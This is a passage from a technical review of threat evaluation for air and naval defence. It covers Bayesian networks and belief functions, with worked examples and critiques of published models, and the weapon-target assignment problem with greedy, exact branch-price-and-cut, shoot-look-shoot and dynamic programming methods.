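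A network can also take in evidence about causes. If air traffic control confirms that track A has an electrical fault, the probability that it is hostile drops to 0.02, because the fault accounts for both cues. If the controllers rule out a fault, the probability rises to 0.79. The officers in Liebhaber and Feher's studies also explained away cues that did not fit, but the designer of a network must state how likely each explanation is.

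Hammond gives a small example with threat itself as a node. An object is capable of harm with a probability of 0.9. It has hostile intent with a probability of 0.7 if it is capable and 0.2 if it is not. Threat is certain if the object has both capability and intent, has a probability of 0.2 with intent alone and 0.1 with capability alone, and is impossible with neither. The probability of a threat is then

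0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.661.

If the crew learns that the object is capable of harm, the figure rises to 0.73. However, nobody can observe "threat" in this sense. An investigator can sometimes establish afterwards whether an aircraft meant to attack, but no data can show that the value of 0.1 for an object with capability and no intent is wrong, because that value is part of the designer's definition of threat.

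A *dynamic Bayesian network* repeats the variables at successive moments and adds a table of probabilities for how they change from one moment to the next. Suppose that between two updates an attacker breaks off with a probability of 0.05 and a harmless aircraft begins an attack with a probability of 0.01. A probability of 0.79 that track A is attacking then falls to 0.76 before any new evidence arrives. If A turns back towards its air lane, which 10% of attackers and 50% of others would do, the probability falls to 0.38. A designer can also model the descent as a state that persists, so that ten radar reports of one descent don't count as ten separate cues.

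Tables grow quickly. A node with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 rows, and an expert has to supply a number for each. A technical note from DSTO, as Australia's defence science organisation was then called, includes a simple threat evaluation network and a version that uses *causal independence* to avoid this. In one common form of causal independence, the noisy-OR gate, each cause has its own probability *p* of producing the effect, and the causes do not interact:

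P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

with one factor for each cause that is present. Three causes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.79. The designer needs five numbers instead of 32, but the formula cannot represent cues that mean something different in combination, such as a descent that is alarming in one place and routine near an airport.

### Networks for air defence

Much of the early work dealt with military situations in general. In *Multi-entity Bayesian networks for situation assessment*, Laskey, Mahoney and colleagues (2003) wanted a system that could represent military doctrine, combine information at several levels of detail and respond as a situation changed. A Bayesian network with a fixed graph does this poorly because the number of aircraft and ships varies. *Situation assessment via Bayesian belief networks* (2002) proposed assembling each network in real time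 from a library of smaller ones.

Okello and Thoms applied Bayesian networks to threat assessment in a 2003 conference paper. *Threat assessment in tactical airborne environments* used a network only for intent and assessed capability separately. This division is reasonable because the evidence for intent is more indirect.

In *Information fusion using Bayesian multinets*, Bladon and Hall (2004) built a separate component network for each class of threat, so that each network needed only the relationships that matter for that class. These networks resemble the templates that officers use, but the officers appeared to keep their first template, while a multinet can keep a probability for every class and revise these probabilities as evidence arrives.

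Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, reviewed the parameters that earlier researchers had suggested for judging aircraft, along with the algorithms for combining them, and based their own network on the findings. They chose a Bayesian network because it can work with imperfect observations, and they applied it to an air defence scenario. Basing the network on a review makes it less dependent on one designer's view of which cues matter. However, the review does not supply the network's probabilities, because a list of relevant cues does not show how often hostile and harmless aircraft display each one.

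### Where priors and tables come from

Designers can measure some of the numbers. From a radar station's logs of ordinary traffic, they can count how many harmless aircraft fail to answer IFF queries and how many descend near the station, and test whether the two cues are independent. In the example, about 10 of 1,000 harmless flights would show both cues if the cues were independent, and about 41 would if faults linked them. A few months of routine records could show which is the case. The resulting probability is 0.54 if the cues are independent and 0.22 if they are linked.

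The probabilities for hostile aircraft are much harder to get, because attacks are rare and attackers conceal and change their methods. Designers usually have to ask experts to estimate them. The thesis *Investigating the applicability of bayesian networks to the analysis of military intelligence* obtained its values from serving military officers, who made one judgement at a time. The network then combined each officer's judgements, and the thesis compared the results with people's intuitive assessments of the whole problem.

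Comparing the probability implied by an officer's separate judgements with the officer's overall impression is a useful test of consistency. If the judgements imply a probability of 0.2 and the overall impression is 0.8, at least one of them should be re-examined. Agreement between the two would not show that either was right.

Designers may not be able to get more data when they want it. In a project on combining evidence from sensors, the University of Skövde produced a first Bayesian network for one scenario and reported needing more data on the manoeuvre to refine it. Designers can simulate tracks, but the simulated attackers behave as the programmers expect, so a network that performs well on them may only reflect the programmers' assumptions.

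Priors are also difficult to set because the share of hostile aircraft near a ship is not stable. It may be close to zero for years and then rise overnight when a conflict starts. A prior that is too low or too high can lead to deaths. Last year's records would give one that is far too low on the first day of a war, while a crew expecting an attack could choose one that is far too high and treat every stray airliner as a probable attacker.

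Designers could reduce the problem by displaying the likelihood ratio separately from the final probability. For track A, the ratio of 14 depends on how aircraft behave, not on how common attackers are. The commander could then set the prior, and the display could show the result for a range of priors. A *credal network* builds such ranges into the calculation by replacing single probabilities with intervals. If the crew knows only that the prior lies between 0.02 and 0.2, the probability that track A is hostile lies between 0.22 and 0.78. This interval reflects the crew's uncertainty, but it gives an officer with little time no clear guidance.

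Separating the prior also creates a new way to count evidence twice. An intelligence warning may lead the commander to raise the prior, and if the network also has a node for intelligence reports, the same warning raises the probability again.

Checking a network's final probabilities requires knowing which tracks proved hostile. If the network is well calibrated, about half of the tracks it rates at 0.5 should be hostile. In peacetime almost no tracks are hostile, so years of records may contain no test of the high probabilities that lead to firing. Good performance on ordinary traffic can show that a network rarely raises false alarms, but not that it would recognise an attack.

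### Belief functions

A probability assessment divides all belief between "hostile" and "not hostile". A belief function can also assign belief, called *mass*, to the set containing both, which represents evidence that does not distinguish between them. Someone who knows nothing about a track puts a mass of 1 on that set, while someone with good evidence that half of such tracks are hostile puts 0.5 on each possibility.

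A belief function gives each set of possible values a mass between 0 and 1, and the masses add up to 1. The *belief* in a claim is the total mass on sets that imply it, and its *plausibility* is the total mass on sets compatible with it. The gap between the two represents ignorance.

*Dempster's rule* combines independent sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to the values that the two sets share. If they share none, the sources conflict, and the rule discards the product and scales up the rest:

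*m*(*A*) = Σ *m*₁(*B*) *m*₂(*C*) / (1 − *K*),

where the sum covers all pairs *B* and *C* whose overlap is *A*, and *K* is the total mass in conflict.

Suppose track A's missing IFF reply is evidence for "hostile" with a belief mass of 0.3, leaving 0.7 uncommitted. Its radar emissions resemble those of a weather radar, which is evidence for "not hostile" with a mass of 0.5, leaving 0.5 uncommitted.

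| | Emissions: not hostile (0.5) | Emissions: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **No reply: hostile (0.3)** | Conflict, 0.15 | Hostile, 0.15 |
| **No reply: uncommitted (0.7)** | Not hostile, 0.35 | Uncommitted, 0.35 |

Dividing by 0.85 gives 0.18 for hostile, 0.41 for not hostile and 0.41 uncommitted. The belief that A is hostile is therefore 0.18 and the plausibility is 0.59.

A decision usually needs a single number. The *pignistic transformation* provides one by sharing each set's mass equally among its members. Half of the uncommitted 0.41 goes to "hostile", bringing its total to 0.38.

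Dempster's rule can give strange results when sources conflict strongly. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "drone", and another assigns 0.99 to "fighter" and 0.01 to "drone". The rule then gives "drone" a mass of 1, although each sensor gave it only 0.01. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same result, so the problem is not unique to belief functions. They do offer a remedy, but the designer has to remember to allow for faulty sensors by leaving some mass uncommitted. If each sensor's 0.99 is cut to 0.89 and the other 0.10 is left uncommitted, the rule gives 0.47 each to "airliner" and "fighter" and only 0.01 to "drone".

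### A network of thirteen variables

An *evidential network* connects variables like a Bayesian network but stores belief functions instead of probability tables. Benavoli and colleagues built one for an encounter between aircraft.

| Part of the model | Variables |
|---|---|
| Result | Threat (0–10) |
| Components of threat | Hostile intent (0–6), capability (0–4) |
| Behaviour and setting | Evasive manoeuvre, fire-control radar on, countermeasures, political climate (each 0 or 1) |
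| Identity | Non-friendly, correct IFF reply, agreement with a flight plan (each 0 or 1) |
| Means of attack | Platform type (six types), weapon engagement range (0–2), imminence (0–2) |

Three sums connect them:

- threat = hostile intent + capability
- hostile intent = evasive manoeuvre + 2 × fire-control radar + countermeasures + political climate + non-friendly
- capability = weapon engagement range + imminence

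Fire-control radar has double weight because switching it on suggests the aircraft intends to fire soon. The designers offered the formula for hostile intent as an illustration and noted that the real relationship would depend on doctrine and rules of engagement.

The other relationships are rules with ranges of confidence. A correct IFF reply indicates a friendly aircraft with 95–100% confidence. A missing reply indicates a non-friendly aircraft with only 10–30% confidence, since replies go missing for many reasons. In that case, the model assigns 0.1 to "non-friendly" and 0.7 to "friendly", and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Following a flight plan is treated like a correct reply, and departing from one like a missing reply, with the same figures. Further rules connect identity to aircraft type and aircraft type to weapon range.

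The sums limit the influence of identity on the threat level. Being non-friendly adds one point out of ten, so an aircraft that is certainly friendly can still reach a threat level of 9 if it manoeuvres with its fire-control radar on during a war. Experienced American officers, by contrast, ranked origin and IFF response highest among their cues. A system using this formula would need a separate check to keep friendly aircraft off the target list.

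### What the model produces

The designers tested three extreme cases: no information, every input at its least threatening value, and every input at its most threatening. Hammond later ran their software and published the resulting probabilities. The last column shows what the stated rules imply for the most threatening inputs.

| Threat level | No information | Low-threat inputs | High-threat inputs | High-threat inputs, from the stated rules |
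|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.09 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With no information, all the mass stays on the full set of threat levels, and the transformation divides it equally among them. In the other two cases, the results shift in the right direction but do not reach certainty, because the rules connecting the variables are uncertain. The model therefore gives sensible results for extreme inputs, but this is a weak test, since a simple sum of the inputs would also pass it.

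The last two columns should be the same, but they differ greatly at level 10, which an aircraft can reach only if it is non-friendly. Under the stated rules, a missing IFF reply and a departure from the flight plan each put 0.7 on "friendly", and Dempster's rule combines them into 0.90 on "friendly". The published figures match to four decimal places if the software does not apply the 30% upper limit and leaves the remaining 0.9 uncommitted after each cue.

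A deeper problem with the stated rules is that combining them can lower the probability that a track is hostile, even when each cue raises it. For track A, with the original prior of 0.02 and independent cues, the missing reply alone gives a probability of 0.16 that the track is hostile, and the descent alone gives 0.11. Both would fit a rule of "10–30%". Bayes' rule combines the cues into 0.54, because each raises the probability above the prior. Dempster's rule combines two rules with a confidence of 10–30% into a pignistic probability of only 0.08.

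This is because the 70% on "friendly" mostly reflects how common harmless aircraft are, which is a prior that the rules count again with every suspicious cue. Belief functions are meant to spare designers from stating priors they don't know, but these rules still contain one, and it is harder to see there. Designers could avoid the repeated counting by describing how hostile and friendly aircraft behave, and entering the base rate once or leaving it uncommitted.

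Benavoli and colleagues also gave the network evidence in nine steps, starting with political tension and an evasive manoeuvre. Next came estimates of imminence and a report that the aircraft was following its flight plan, then information on the aircraft's type, a missing IFF reply, countermeasures and finally an active fire-control radar. All threat levels were equally probable at the start, but by the end the probabilities were concentrated around level 8, the most likely.

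They then varied one input at a time and found that the fire-control radar had the most influence, which they acknowledged follows directly from its double weight. But in the published figures, the threat rises by three levels when the radar goes from off to on, and a weight of two allows a rise of exactly two. Either the table contains an error or the software used a different weight.

### The naval version

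Hammond adapted the approach for an Australian study of ships defending themselves against threats above water. He developed his 16-variable model after some consultation with navy experts. He replaced hostile intent with "attack possibility", reasoning that a crew has only circumstantial knowledge of an enemy's intentions, and added variables for weaponry, weather and the risk of friendly fire.

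The weather and friendly-fire variables feed into "firing constraints", which should lower a track's priority when shooting would be difficult or dangerous. The published formula adds these constraints to the priority instead of subtracting them. Including them is questionable anyway, because an incoming missile is no less dangerous in bad weather. A system that keeps threat separate from engagement feasibility can show the crew that a dangerous track is also hard to engage safely, while a single score may just move that track down the list.

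In a trial run, the model spread the probability over threat levels 5 to 10, with most of it on 6 and 7. Hammond warned readers to infer nothing from this result until someone had validated the software. The code came without a manual, he was probably the first person to use it since the original work, and entering his model took more than 1,000 lines. The study shows that others can adapt the method to ships, with effort, but provides no evidence that it ranks threats well.

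### Whether representing ignorance changes a decision

Hammond prefers evidential networks mainly because a Bayesian network cannot distinguish equal probabilities from total ignorance. This is true of its final number, but the pignistic transformation also removes the distinction, since it turns a completely uncommitted mass into 0.5 for each of two possibilities. An officer who sees only that number does not benefit from the belief function.

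The distinction can still affect the result when more evidence arrives. Suppose the next cue assigns a mass of 0.5 to "not hostile" and leaves the rest uncommitted. The pignistic probability of "hostile" falls to 0.25 if the system started from ignorance, but to 0.33 if it started with a mass of 0.5 on each possibility. A system that drops a track from its list when this probability is below 0.3 would drop it only in the first case.

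The difference can be larger in a network. If a designer replaced ignorance in the model of thirteen variables with equal probabilities for every input, the model's sums would concentrate probability in the middle threat levels. Level 5 would have a probability of 0.21, and levels 8 to 10 together would have only 0.09, compared with 0.27 in the evidential network. A Bayesian network with careless default values can thus suggest that an unknown track is probably a moderate threat, which is a valid argument for belief functions.

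However, the 0.27 depends partly on the scale. It is three levels out of eleven, and a designer who used only "low", "medium" and "high" would get 0.33 for "high" with the same lack of information. The average threat level is 5 under both methods, so a system that ranked tracks by their average would give the unknown track the same rank under either.

Ignorance matters most when the crew can act on it, by waiting or by pointing a sensor at the track. To do so, they need to see the gap between belief and plausibility. Hammond suggests displaying plausibility values or confidence intervals and having human-factors specialists study the choice. A belief interval shows that information is missing but not which question to ask first. A Bayesian system could help the crew choose by listing the cues nobody has observed and calculating how far each could move the probability. For track A, the crew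 would ask about an electrical fault, since the answer would move the probability from 0.22 to either 0.02 or 0.79.

### The cost in complexity

A probability distribution over eleven threat levels is specified by ten independent numbers, while a belief function can put mass on any of the 2,047 non-empty sets of those levels. Designers use only a few of these sets in practice, but the number of possible sets grows steeply when variables are combined. The thirteen variables of Benavoli and colleagues have 2,661,120 joint combinations, and a belief function could in principle assign mass to any set of those combinations. When they tried to do the full calculation directly, their computer had not finished after 48 hours.

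They solved this with a *binary join tree*, which combines belief functions two at a time and eliminates each variable once no remaining belief function involves it. Eliminating variables this way doesn't change the result, so the answer is exact. The largest group of variables in their faster tree had only 385 combinations of values, and the calculation took 3 seconds. When one input changes, the program recalculates only the path from that input to the result. New evidence on imminence, for instance, affects 5 of the tree's 29 nodes.

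Bayesian networks use similar trees, and exact calculations on them can also become slow if many variables depend on one another. Modern computers would take far less than 3 seconds for this model, but its example has only six platform types, and its designers expected a realistic list to include hundreds.

Slow computation is easier to fix than rules that officers cannot readily check. Hammond notes that a Bayesian network can approximate the IFF rules with two probabilities, 0.95 and 0.20, whereas the evidential version spreads its mass over six overlapping sets. An air defence officer can question the claim that 20% of silent aircraft are non-friendly, but few could check six masses on sets of paired values, or notice that two such rules turn suspicious behaviour into evidence of friendliness.

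## Assigning weapons as an optimisation problem

Once every track has a threat value, choosing weapons becomes the mathematical problem of distributing them over targets to minimise expected damage. Operations researchers have studied this *weapon-target assignment problem* since the 1950s. They take threat values and kill probabilities as given, so a proof that one assignment is the best holds only for those inputs, which may be doubtful.

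### The static problem

In the *static* version, the defender commits every weapon at once, before seeing any results. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the usual formula. Let *V*ⱼ be the value of target *j*, and *p*ᵢⱼ the kill probability of weapon *i* against it. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if weapon *i* fires at target *j* and 0 if it does not. The aim is to minimise

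Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ,

where each weapon has exactly one target. The product is the chance that target *j* survives every shot at it, so the sum is the expected surviving value of the attackers.

Suppose target 1 has a value of 10 and target 2 a value of 8, and the defender has two weapons with these kill probabilities (the numbers in this and the later examples are fictional unless a source is named):

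| Weapon | Against target 1 | Against target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

There are four ways to use both weapons.

| Weapons on target 1 | Weapons on target 2 | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.15 = 3.2 |
| 1 and 2 | None | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 |
| None | 1 and 2 | 10 + 8 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 10.96 |

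A *greedy* method makes the best single pairing first, then the best of those that remain. Here it first sends weapon 1 to target 1, which removes 9 units of expected value, more than any other pairing. Weapon 2 then goes to target 2, which leaves 7.4 units, while the best possible assignment leaves 3.2. This is the same failure as in the earlier example of the missile and the gun.

Multiplying survival chances assumes that shots succeed or fail independently, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a weapon never works against a fifth of targets, perhaps because they can outmanoeuvre it, and kills the rest with a probability of 0.875. Its average kill probability is 0.7, so the formula gives a target a 0.09 chance of surviving two shots. The true figure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or 0.21, and further shots can't reduce it below 0.2. A defender who trusted the formula would keep firing the same weapon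 when a different one was needed.

### When errors in threat values matter

In the example, both weapons should go to target 1 only if

0.02*V*₁ + *V*₂ < 0.2*V*₁ + 0.15*V*₂,

which means that target 1 must be worth more than about 4.7 times as much as target 2. At the other extreme, both should go to target 2 only if it is worth about 27 times as much as target 1. If target 2 has a value of 8, the best assignment is therefore the same for any value of target 1 from 0.3 to 37.8.

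So quite large errors in a target's value can leave the assignment unchanged. The probability that track A was hostile ranged from 0.22 to 0.78 depending on the prior, a factor of 3.5. If a system multiplied that probability by a fixed amount of damage, target 1's value might range from 10 to 35, and the weapons would go to the same targets across that whole range.

Errors that cross the threshold change the assignment, and how much worse the result is depends on how far they cross it. If target 1 is really worth 10 and the system puts it at 50, it sends both weapons there and leaves 8.2 instead of 3.2. If the true value is 37 and the system puts it at 39, the assignment is also wrong, but it leaves 8.74 instead of 8.6. Near the threshold, the recommendation may flip back and forth as the estimates fluctuate, which would confuse an operator even though the two choices are about equally good.

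A more serious problem is that the formula has no penalty for destroying a harmless aircraft. By this formula, any track with a threat value above zero is worth shooting at if there are weapons to spare. A designer could replace the threat value with a net benefit, equal to the probability that the track is hostile times the damage it would do, minus the probability that it is harmless times the harm of shooting it down. With a hostile probability of 0.22 and damage of 10, the net benefit is negative once that harm exceeds 2.8. Without such a term, someone has to decide which tracks are legitimate targets before the optimisation starts.

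### Protecting assets instead of destroying targets

The formula above is *target-based*. An *asset-based* objective counts what the defender wants to keep. Hosein and Athans, in *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, a progress report from MIT written around 1989, maximise

Σₖ *W*ₖ × Πᵢ (1 − *d*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*x*ᵢ),

where *W*ₖ is the value of asset *k* and the product covers the missiles aimed at it. Missile *i* destroys the asset with probability *d*ᵢ if it gets through, *p*ᵢ is the kill probability of one interceptor against it, and *x*ᵢ is the number of interceptors fired at it.

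The two objectives can lead to opposite plans. Suppose three missiles are heading for each of two equally valuable assets, any missile that gets through destroys its asset, and the defender has six interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.5.

| Plan | Missiles expected to get through | Assets expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor for every missile | 3 | 0.25 |
| Two for each missile aimed at one asset, none for the other | 3.75 | 0.42 |

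Spreading the interceptors evenly stops more missiles, but it probably loses both assets. Hosein and Athans report the same effect in a larger case with ten assets, ten missiles aimed at each, and 200 interceptors with a kill probability of 0.6. The best static plan leaves five assets undefended and fires four interceptors at every missile heading for the other five. On average 3.9 assets survive, compared with 1.7 under an even spread.

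An asset-based objective is closer to the purpose of air defence, but it requires the defender to know where each missile is going. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) handles this uncertainty by averaging losses over several attack scenarios, weighted by probability. Someone must still supply the scenarios. The values assigned to assets also carry more moral weight than the values in the target-based version, because they determine who goes undefended. The assets Hosein and Athans had in mind included population centres.

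Results also depend heavily on kill probabilities. If ten missiles attack one asset and the defender fires two interceptors at each, the asset's probability of survival is 0.17 when each interceptor's kill probability is 0.6, 0.39 when it is 0.7, and 0.66 when it is 0.8. A modest overestimate of the kill probability can therefore make a defence that will probably fail look like one that will probably succeed.

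### Why the problem is hard

If each target could receive only one weapon, this would be the ordinary assignment problem of matching people to jobs, which computers solve easily. The problem is harder when several weapons can fire at one target, because the value of each shot then depends on the others. Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, showed that a linear program would still ordinarily give a close approximation. *On Optimum Target Assignments* (1959) gave an explicit solution for a model that counts only how many targets are destroyed, and an algorithm for a special case in which targets have individual values.

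With 20 weapons and 20 targets there are 20²⁰ possible assignments, or about 10²⁶, which is too many to check one by one. In 1986 Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved that, for the general problem, deciding whether some assignment leaves a surviving value below a given figure is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed assignment quickly, but a method that always found a suitable one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

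*How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) describes the result more cautiously, as showing that the problem is "at least weakly" NP-complete. A weakly NP-complete problem may be hard only when its numbers have very many digits, and kill probabilities never do in practice. The paper also gives an algorithm that, for a fixed number of targets, comes as close to the optimum as the user likes in a reasonable time.

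The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show that a typical raid is hard to solve, or that a near-optimal answer is hard to find. It still influenced the algorithms people built. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the US missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, cites NP-completeness as the reason for using *heuristics*, methods that usually find good answers but guarantee nothing. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no existing exact method solved even 20 weapons against 20 targets. Its own algorithms solved problems with up to 80 of each, and came close to the optimum with 200 of each within seconds.

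### Greedy search and metaheuristics

Greedy search performs badly in the first example because the two weapons have different strengths. When all the interceptors are identical, greedy search is optimal for the target-based problem. Each further shot at a target removes less expected value than the one before, so taking the most valuable shot at every step never rules out a better combination. Suppose targets with values of 10 and 4 face three interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7. Successive shots at the first target remove an expected 7, 2.1 and 0.63, and shots at the second remove 2.8 and 0.84. The three largest numbers are 7, 2.8 and 2.1, so the first target gets two interceptors and the second gets one.

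If the targets are identical too, the best assignment spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves this for a single salvo and compares it with assigning interceptors at random. With ten interceptors, ten threats and a kill probability of 0.7, three threats get through on average under an even spread and 4.8 under a random one. Batteries that choose targets without coordinating produce a roughly random assignment, so the gap gives some idea of how much coordination helps.

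Most published methods for mixed weapons are *metaheuristics*, general search procedures that do not depend on the structure of the problem. A genetic algorithm, for instance, starts with random assignments, combines parts of the better ones, makes small random changes and repeats. Particle swarm methods move a set of candidates towards the best solution any of them has found. Pytlak and colleagues list many others, including some named after bees and fish.

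These methods can handle almost any objective or constraint. A designer can stop them at any moment and use the best assignment found so far, but they do not show how far that assignment is from the optimum. Experiments are needed to find which method does best in a fixed number of seconds, and Swedish researchers have compared greedy search with particle swarm optimisation in this way.

### Exact methods that put prices on weapons

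The case for using heuristics became much weaker in 2025. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) found exact solutions in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours, and handled 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

One method first lists *patterns*, the sets of weapons that might fire at a given target. Each pattern has a fixed surviving value, so the program doesn't have to multiply probabilities while it searches. It only has to choose one pattern for each target without using any weapon twice. This makes the problem linear, but 20 weapons give more than a million patterns for each target.

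The program therefore begins with a few patterns and looks for useful ones to add. It first solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of patterns. The solution shows how much expected value one more weapon of each kind would save. The program uses these figures to check, for each target, whether a new pattern would save enough to justify the weapons it uses. If so, it adds the pattern and solves the problem again.

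The two-weapon example shows how prices work. Suppose weapon 1 has a price of 4 and weapon 2 a price of 1.

| Pattern | Target 1: surviving value + price | Target 2: surviving value + price |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon | 10 + 0 = 10 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Weapon 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 |
| Weapon 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 6.4 + 1 = 7.4 |
| Both | 0.2 + 5 = 5.2 | 0.96 + 5 = 5.96 |

The pattern with the lowest total is now weapon 2 for target 1 and weapon 1 for target 2, so the two choices do not conflict. The prices also prove that this assignment is the best. Every plan has a total of at least 3 + 5.2 = 8.2 including prices. The weapons' prices account for at most 5 of that, so every plan leaves at least 3.2, which is the amount this assignment leaves.

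In larger problems, the solution may still contain fractions of patterns when the program has no more useful patterns to add. The program then adds constraints that exclude some fractional solutions (*cuts*) and splits the problem into cases (*branches*). For example, one branch might require a certain weapon to fire at a certain target, while the other forbids it.

Pytlak and colleagues programmed the method themselves and timed it on a desktop computer with a processor several years old.

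| Targets | Weapons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 s |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 4.5 s |
| 2,500 | 3,750 | 114 s |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 s |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 1,169 s |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 184 s |

Solution time depends on the ratio of weapons to targets as well as the size of the problem. With 5,000 targets, the method took about 50 times longer for 7,500 weapons than for 5,000, probably because more weapons per target leave more combinations to compare. But the slow cases are far larger than any raid a ship or battery could face. With 200 weapons and 200 targets, the method took about 0.1 seconds, while the same researchers put the time for the original nonlinear formula at tens of minutes.

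Another approach replaces the curve in the objective with short straight segments. Norkin places one set below the curve and another above it, which bounds the error. His program assigned 65 weapons of three types to 14 targets in 0.185 seconds on a laptop. Pytlak and colleagues built a version that was slower than Bertsimas and Paskov's method but took under two seconds on problems of 500 by 1,000, and they consider it easier to add constraints to.

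This could decide which method is more useful on a ship, where weapons share guidance radars and can interfere with one another. The test problems included no such restrictions, and their values and kill probabilities were synthetic. For the plain static problem at realistic sizes, though, computing time is no longer a good reason to accept a poor assignment, as it was for designers in the 1980s.

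### Shooting, looking and shooting again

A static plan wastes shots on targets that are already dead. Suppose an interceptor has a kill probability of 0.7. Two fired together kill the target with a probability of 0.91. With shoot-look-shoot, the defender fires the second only if the first misses. The kill probability is the same, but the average number of shots is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 instead of 2. For up to *n* shots the average is

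(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *p*.

Against 100 such targets, the defender would use about 130 interceptors instead of 200. (Norkin gives a formula for this average that omits the case in which every shot misses, so it yields 1.12.)

The saving depends on having enough time. Against track B, two 40-second cycles would just fit with no delay. If the interceptor's flight took 50 seconds instead of 30, the ship would not have time to check the result of the first shot and fire again, so it would have to fire both interceptors at once. *Dynamic* assignment models represent these time limits by dividing the engagement into intervals, with a separate kill probability for each weapon, target and interval.

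It also depends on judging hits correctly. If the crew mistakes one miss in ten for a hit, the target's chance of surviving rises from 0.09 to 0.11, because the crew sometimes withholds a second shot that was needed. But looking also gives the defender evidence about whether the weapon works against this target. In the earlier case of a weapon that never works against a fifth of targets, a miss raises the probability that the target is of that kind from 0.2 to 0.67. A second shot with the same weapon would then have a kill probability of only 0.29, so the defender should switch weapons if it can.

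Hosein and Athans applied shoot-look-shoot to their ten assets. In the first stage, the defender fires 100 of the 200 interceptors, one at each missile. About 40 missiles survive, leaving 100 interceptors to use against them. On average, at least 7.1 assets survive, compared with 3.9 under the static plan, and the defender no longer has to abandon five of them from the start. With only 100 interceptors but a kill probability of 0.8, shoot-look-shoot raises the average from 3.3 to at least 6.3. These are large gains, but the calculation assumes perfect assessment and enough time for two full stages.

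The order of weapons also matters. If interceptors have a kill probability of 0.7 in one stage and 0.5 in the other, at least 7.7 assets survive when the 0.7 stage comes first, and between 6.9 and 7.2 when it comes second. Killing more missiles early leaves more interceptors for each missile that survives.

### Planning ahead with the Bellman equation

Deciding how many shots to fire now requires an estimate of what the remaining weapons will be worth later. The *Bellman equation* expresses this exactly. Let the state *s* record which targets are alive and which weapons remain, and let *J*ₜ(*s*) be the lowest expected loss from interval *t* onwards. Then

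*J*ₜ(*s*) = minimum over assignments *x* of E[*J*ₜ₊₁(*s*′) | *s*, *x*],

where *s*′ is the uncertain state after the shots, and the loss after the last interval is the value of the surviving targets. A program solves the equation backwards, starting from the end.

Suppose a ship has two interceptors with a kill probability of 0.7. A drone with a value of 2 is within reach, and the ship has time for one shot at it. There is an 80% chance that a missile with a value of 10 will arrive later, when the ship will have to fire whatever it has left at once. Two interceptors would reduce the expected loss from that missile to 0.8 × 10 × 0.09 = 0.72, and one would reduce it to 0.8 × 10 × 0.3 = 2.4. The choices are then:

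- Fire at the drone: 2 × 0.3 + 2.4 = 3.0.
- Hold fire: 2 + 0.72 = 2.72.

The ship should let the drone through. It would do better to fire if the chance of a missile in a later wave were below 67%. A static plan that considered only the drone would fire whatever that chance was.

Exact solutions quickly become impractical as the number of threats grows. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that *n* threats have 2ⁿ possible combinations of survivors. With 30 threats, there are more than a billion combinations, and about 59 quadrillion ways to divide 30 interceptors among the threats. The researchers therefore looked for simple rules that come close to the optimum when the defender can fire a fixed number of interceptors per round and sees the results of each round before the next.

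The simplest approach is to divide each round's fire evenly among the surviving threats. They proved that this is optimal if all the threats are equally hard to kill, or if the defender can fire no more than two interceptors per round. It requires no estimates of kill probability, which is an advantage when those estimates are poor. If the number of interceptors per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, an even spread takes at most a fixed number of extra rounds to clear the attack, however large it is. But even one extra round matters, because for a threat like track B it would take 40 seconds.

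Spreading interceptors evenly can be a mistake when some threats are harder to hit than others. In one example, a defender faces three threats and can fire three interceptors in each of three rounds. A single shot misses the threats with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. To have the best chance of killing all three by the deadline, the defender should start by firing two interceptors at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest. Firing one at each would ensure that no shot is wasted, but would give a lower chance of killing all three. The better allocation is sound only if the easiest threat is far enough away to be left for a later round.

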